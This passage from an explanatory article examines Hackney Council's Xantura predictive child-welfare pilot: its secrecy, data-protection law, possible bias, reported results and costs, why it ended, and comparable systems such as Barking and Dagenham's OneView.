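The campaign group Unlock Democracy objected mainly to the secrecy. Its director, Alexandra Runswick, argued that commercial sensitivity should not override democratic accountability, and that a company working for local government should expect to explain how its software selects people. The council replied that it wanted to finish the trial and analyse the results before sharing details. That is a reasonable argument for withholding early results, but not for concealing which records the system used, since it was already processing residents' data.

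The Hackney Citizen's editorial *Risk business* accepted that the algorithm might save lives but objected to the council using residents' data without their knowledge to judge how they raised their families. The council later responded that social workers routinely had access to such information, including records of domestic abuse and youth offending. This was true of many individual records, but a social worker normally opens a family's file because somebody has raised a concern. Matching existing records across a borough to decide whose file to open is a new use of the data.

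Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studies automated welfare systems, told the Guardian that human assumptions about "what a safe family looks like" run throughout such models. In a reply to Liddicott's interview, Keddell and Stanley pointed out that council records contain far more about poor families, who depend on public services, than about richer ones. The council said it was "extremely mindful" of possible bias. A Xantura developer's more specific answer was to compare the ages, ethnicities and deprivation of the families the model flagged with those in the council's existing caseload. But if the caseload is itself skewed, a biased model will match it well. Hackney also reportedly did not supply data on race, so the company could not have checked for racial bias there without obtaining that data separately.

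Keddell and Stanley also objected that money for software could have paid for services, and that better targeting does not make up for services that are too small. EY and Xantura argued that the software would free staff time. Their slides set a target of cutting information-gathering work by 30% to 50%.

Dencik and colleagues could find no clear way for a family whom the model wrongly identified as high risk to challenge the assessment or have it removed. The council answered that the software made no decisions, because a social worker judged every case. But a social worker can correct an error only if the records reveal it, and a parent who does not know about the alert cannot point out the error. The council also gave inconsistent accounts of what followed an alert. In March 2018 it reported that alerts had already led to early interventions, but in October it said that they did not prompt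 any action.

### Data protection law before and after May 2018

The Data Protection Act 1998 governed the pilot until 25 May 2018, when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 took effect. Neither regime required consent in every case, so the lack of consent did not by itself make the EHPS unlawful. A council could use personal data it needed for its public functions, with stricter conditions for sensitive records such as those about health. The Children's Commissioner for England has warned that too many practitioners still see consent as the most effective basis for sharing safeguarding data, although other legal duties provide a stronger one.

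The change in the law strengthened people's right to object, although they still had to know about the processing to use it. Under the 1998 Act, a resident had to show that the processing was likely to cause substantial and unwarranted damage or distress. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a resident can object to processing for a public task, and the council must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

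Both regimes also required organisations to tell people how they used their data, with exceptions. The council's claim that telling people could prejudice the process resembles an exception in Article 14 of the GDPR. That exception applies when an organisation did not collect the data directly from the person and telling them would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The organisation must still protect people's interests in other ways, including by making the information public. The exception would therefore be a weak defence for a council that neither told families about the system nor explained it properly to the public.

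The law still covered the data after codes replaced names, because the GDPR treats pseudonymised data as personal if someone can still link them to an individual. But in Essex, rules for a separate project barred people from requesting their own records on the grounds that pseudonymised data were no longer personal, according to Privacy International's *British local authorities adopt predictive analytics to identify need for child services*. The GDPR also made impact assessments compulsory for high-risk processing, as guidance in Camden Council's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* explains. Hackney had already carried out a privacy assessment.

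Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Gillies and colleagues argue that councils read this too narrowly when they treat any human involvement as enough to avoid it. They are right that a person who merely approves a computer's choice should not count. But the article does not cover all profiling, and it probably did not apply to the EHPS if Hackney's social workers really weighed each case. The council would still have had to inform people and process their data fairly.

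The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the Guardian in September 2018 that it would ask councils about their predictive systems. This may not have meant a formal investigation. Dencik and colleagues found no public report by December 2018, and Redden and colleagues mention no finding in their account of the Hackney pilot four years later. The lack of a known published outcome does not show that the regulator approved of what Hackney did.

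## What the pilot found, why it ended and what followed

Hackney Council withheld its evaluation reports on the EHPS, so the known results come from press statements and answers to FOI requests.

| Result | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| 80% of alerts "valid" | Apolitical in 2017; the Hackney Citizen repeated it in October 2018 |
| 350 alerts | Hackney Council, to the Guardian in September 2018 |
| Seven children who would benefit from early help and whom the council had not known about | Hackney Council, in FOI answers that the Hackney Citizen published in October 2019 |
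| 17% of alerts concerned families on benefits | The Hackney Citizen in October 2019 |

Seven children is a small number for at least 350 alerts, about one in fifty if each child came from a separate alert. But as of March 2018 the council had used the system only for people already in contact with statutory agencies, so it had little chance of finding anyone new. An alert could also be useful if it showed that a known family's problems were getting worse, but the council published no count of such cases.

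The 80% figure dates from the testing period, before the monthly lists began, and is a claim about precision, the share of alerts that were correct. A hypothetical list of 20 families with 80% precision would have 16 correct alerts and four errors. Its recall, the share of families needing help that it included, would be 16% if 100 families in the borough needed help and 4% if 400 did. High precision is also easier to reach on a short list, which includes only the families with the highest estimated risk.

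It is unclear what made an alert "valid". *Critical analytics?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of Xantura's software in Barking and Dagenham, quotes results from another, unnamed London borough. In those results, the software was 80–85% accurate at identifying cases that would have reached crisis point without early support, and 55% of the cases it flagged later went to a statutory service. The unnamed borough may be Hackney, which a partner at EY cited as a success in June 2019.

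Both results are hard to interpret. If staff helped a family after an alert, nobody can observe what would have happened without that help. And if the alert led staff to open a case, that does not confirm the alert was right.

Hackney could have avoided both problems by recording the alerts without using them, then checking later which families had got into difficulty. It is unclear whether the council did this. In March 2018 it credited the alerts with early interventions, but that October it said they had prompted no action. Redden and colleagues also cite a 2018 report that alerts had led to support for 400 families through the Troubled Families programme.

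The 400 families cannot each have had their own alert, since the council counted only 350 alerts that September. The figure may include families whom staff found for the programme through ordinary data matching. The October statement may have meant only that the software triggered no action automatically, since the same spokesperson said social workers decided whether to offer support. The Hackney Citizen took it to mean that children's services had not acted on the alerts at all. If the newspaper was right, the pilot had not yet helped any family or saved any money.

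### What a test for bias would have needed

Hackney said it was considering bias as part of the trial, but it published no test. It said in its FOI answers that "specific analysis" would be needed to show how characteristics such as race and religion appeared among the alerts, which suggests that nobody had done that analysis.

Even without data on race, the model could have learned racial bias from past referrals. To test for this, the council would have had to add ethnicity to the alerts after the model had run and compare precision and recall between groups. If, for example, 75% of alerts about white families proved correct but only 50% of those about Black families did, that would suggest the model was flagging Black families on weaker evidence. To compare recall, the council would also have needed to know what happened to families without an alert.

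The test would also need a sound measure of which alerts were correct. Social workers' later decisions would be a poor measure because they might contain the same bias. It would be better for experienced staff to review a sample of cases without knowing the family's ethnicity or whether the software had flagged the family. Even then, 350 alerts might be too few, because in a group with 20 alerts, changing one judgement would move precision by five percentage points.

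The 17% figure for families on benefits looks low in a borough where 43% of children live in poverty. The model may not have singled out poor families, or the council may have supplied records of only some benefits. Without the share of all families in the data who were on benefits, one cannot tell which explanation is right or whether the model was biased against poor families.

### What the pilot cost

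Hackney had paid Xantura £361,400 since 2015. London Councils' Capital Ambition Board contributed £91,400 of this through London Ventures, and the council paid the remaining £270,000. The total comes to about £51,600 for each of the seven newly found children, including about £38,600 of the council's own money.

These sums are rough. The council's accounts listed the payments as "consultancy fees" or "computer licences", and in 2018 the Hackney Citizen could not establish whether all of them were for the EHPS. A year later it attributed the full amount to the system without explaining why. If some of the money paid for other work, the cost per child was lower. But the total leaves out the time council staff spent preparing data and reading alerts. A pilot also includes development costs that routine use would not repeat.

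The cost per child also leaves out any benefit to families the council already knew. Liddicott put the cost of a year in care at about £50,000, so the pilot would have covered its payments to Xantura by preventing about seven years of care in total, such as one year each for seven children. That is a modest target for a service with hundreds of children in care, but the council has published no evidence that the alerts prevented any time in care.

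### The decision to stop

The Hackney Citizen reported on 30 October 2019 that the council had ended the pilot. The Guardian's *Councils scrapping use of algorithms in benefit and welfare decisions* reported it again in August 2020, using research by the Data Justice Lab.

The council said the pilot had not produced the expected benefits. The available data were more limited than it had first thought and varied in quality, so the system could not provide "sufficiently useful insights to justify further investment". Redden and colleagues add that the software was reportedly incompatible with other council systems and that collecting the data was difficult. Because so little information is public, they conclude only cautiously that the council decided internally to end the pilot, on grounds of effectiveness.

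The council's account is plausible, because social workers could already see the kinds of record the trial used. Software that combines familiar records may save staff time, but they are less likely to learn anything new from it. Adding health or police records might have made the alerts more informative, but it would have made the secrecy harder to defend.

Privacy was the critics' main objection, but the council did not give it as a reason for ending the pilot. Darren Martin, vice-chair of Hackney Liberal Democrats, supported using technology to find vulnerable children but accused the council of "complete disregard" for people's privacy. He called for public consultation and full disclosure of the data before any similar trial. He also welcomed the shelving of a plan to use a similar system to identify residents at risk of not paying their council tax. Criticism may have made the council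 less willing to continue the pilot, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Whether the problem was peculiar to Hackney

Other governments have dropped similar systems for similar reasons. Redden and colleagues identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the UK and the United States had paused or cancelled. Ten were in the UK, and five of the 61 concerned child protection. Thirty-one had gone into use, nine ended after a pilot or test, and three ended during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

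Doubts about effectiveness, the reason Hackney gave, contributed to 31 of the 61 cancellations, more than any other factor. Criticism or protest by civil society contributed to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias contributed to 13. The categories overlap because some systems were cancelled for several reasons. The researchers found their cases through experts and keyword searches and did not count systems that survived, so the study cannot show how often such projects fail.

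A more direct test came in September 2020 from What Works for Children's Social Care, an organisation that promotes the use of evidence in English social work. Its researchers spent 18 months building their own models with four councils, in the North West, South West, West Midlands and South East. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that the councils supplied three to seven years of records, which the models used to predict eight outcomes, such as whether a child would be on a protection plan or in care within six to 12 months of a first contact. Each prediction began at a point where a social worker had to make a decision about the case.

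The researchers built four versions of the model for each outcome. This let them compare models with and without text from social workers' reports, and see how well a model performed when trained only on earlier data, as it would be in real use. They set a minimum precision of 65% in advance, though they considered even that too low for use with real families.

None of the models reached it. On average they missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. Adding the text improved some predictions and worsened others. This surprised Michael Sanders, the organisation's director, whose earlier research in a single borough had found a large benefit from text. He suggested that changes in staff, computer systems and ways of working make written notes an unreliable basis for prediction.

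The study also polled 129 social workers. The most popular use for such a tool was identifying families for early help, the purpose of the EHPS, but only 26% supported that use. Another 34% thought councils should not use predictive tools at all.

The Association of Directors of Children's Services (ADCS) replied that the study had not asked whether such models could ever work, and thought the idea might be worth exploring further. Private suppliers argued that their systems drew on a wider range of data. Both points are fair, and the study did not test Xantura's software. But Hackney had tried a system that used a wider range of data and still found it too limited. Sanders argued that anyone who believed predictive models worked should now publish their results. In *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), Clayton, Sanders and colleagues likewise saw good reasons to be sceptical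 of any predictive tool then available.

### OneView in Barking and Dagenham

Barking and Dagenham used Xantura's software with more data and more support than Hackney had. The council approved the OneView system in December 2018, under a four-year contract with EY worth £1.025 million. Researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute studied it between May and September 2020, at the council's invitation. They saw 49 agreements covering 1,418 types of data from five departments. The council had its own data scientists, ran workshops on the models and required users to take a 90-minute training session.

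OneView sent an early help alert if the predicted chance of statutory intervention within nine months was above 80% and a triggering event, such as a school exclusion, had occurred. The children's alerts began in September 2019 and the council paused them in January 2020, citing limited capacity. Staff still wanted health and police records before they would rely on the system.

In the council's own test on past cases, 88% of the alerts that OneView would have produced from January 2019 data concerned children who later went into care. Such a test overstates a model's accuracy if its developers used the same records to build it, and the published account does not rule this out. The figure also does not show how many children the alerts missed.

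In a live test, the team running OneView planned to find 33 families who were unknown to the council but might later need statutory help. It stopped after nine because frontline workers said they already knew all of them. The team insisted the alerts were correct. Seven of the families had received help but were no longer receiving it, and the information about the other two had been out of date. The two sides had not agreed on what "known" meant. Hackney's count of seven previously unknown children depends on the same definition, which the council has not published.

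OneView had better checks for bias than Hackney is known to have had. Barking and Dagenham generally kept ethnicity out of the predictions but could use it for monitoring, and Xantura produced reports on bias by age and eight other factors. One report showed that a model made too few predictions for children aged one and under, because it had little data about them. But only one or two council employees could see the reports, and several staff told the researchers they had never heard bias discussed.

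The financial case also depended heavily on prevention. By December 2019 the council expected to save £1.132 million in children's services over three years, including £777,000 from intervening before families' needs grew and £55,000 from saving staff time. The council had not yet found a way to measure whether alerts led to better outcomes.

Staff were more positive about the parts of OneView that did not predict anything. Some early help workers found its summaries of a family's records useful, and staff valued a separate tool that listed residents at high risk from COVID-19. That tool had a clear purpose, and users could see which risk factors it used. Staff often could not tell why the system had flagged someone in a child risk alert.

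The study covered only the system's early months and did not evaluate its accuracy or its effect on families. In October 2023 Xantura withdrew its employees' consent to take part, so the institute removed their quotes and left out what they had said about the risk factors. Barking and Dagenham's chief executive, Fiona Taylor, wrote in 2024 that much had changed since the research. She said OneView saved hundreds of hours of staff time a month and helped the council reach vulnerable residents weeks before it received national data on them. She described using advanced analytics to identify people for early intervention as a future plan, which suggests that predicting risk to children was not then the system's main use.

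### What councils use and must disclose now

Hackney Council attributes the recent fall in referrals to screening by MASH staff and to a consultation line for other professionals. In 2025 the line took 332 requests from education staff and 140 from health staff. That summer, the MASH introduced a quicker review for repeat referrals about the same issue within three months. Repeat referrals fell from 27% of all referrals in April to 17% in October. None of these methods needs a predictive model, although the council could still have one elsewhere.

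Barking and Dagenham has continued with data matching. The council's tender notice *Data Analytics Solution* (December 2025) sought a supplier for its data platform from April 2026. The estimated value was £500,000 for three years, with a possible two-year extension. The existing platform still included children's social care records. An earlier notice, reproduced on the procurement website Stotles, names Xantura as the supplier until March 2026 and gives homelessness and falls as examples of what the predictive models cover.

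The number of English councils that predict risks to children is uncertain. Sanders, in *We need to talk about machine learning*, estimated that around ten used machine learning to identify risky cases, but that estimate is several years old. Asking councils is also an unreliable way to count them. Gillies and colleagues found in 2021 that some councils denied using data analytics because they called it "data matching" or did not class their family work as children's services, although many of them had systems capable of prediction.

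A public register would help, but councils do not have to contribute to the national one. Since 2022 the government has run the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. In February 2024 it announced that central government departments would have to take part. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) set out which bodies and tools the requirement covered. Government guidance only encourages the rest of the public sector to publish records, though ministers said in 2024 that they intended to extend the requirement. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, confirms that the mandate excludes local government in England. Some councils have published records voluntarily, but the register held only 59 records in total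 when the partnership wrote its account.

If Hackney ran the same pilot under these rules, it would still have to answer FOI requests and tell people how it used their data, subject to the exceptions in each law. It would not have to publish a record of the algorithm. If it did, it could leave out information that would harm a company's commercial interests, which is the reason Xantura gave for keeping the EHPS indicators secret.
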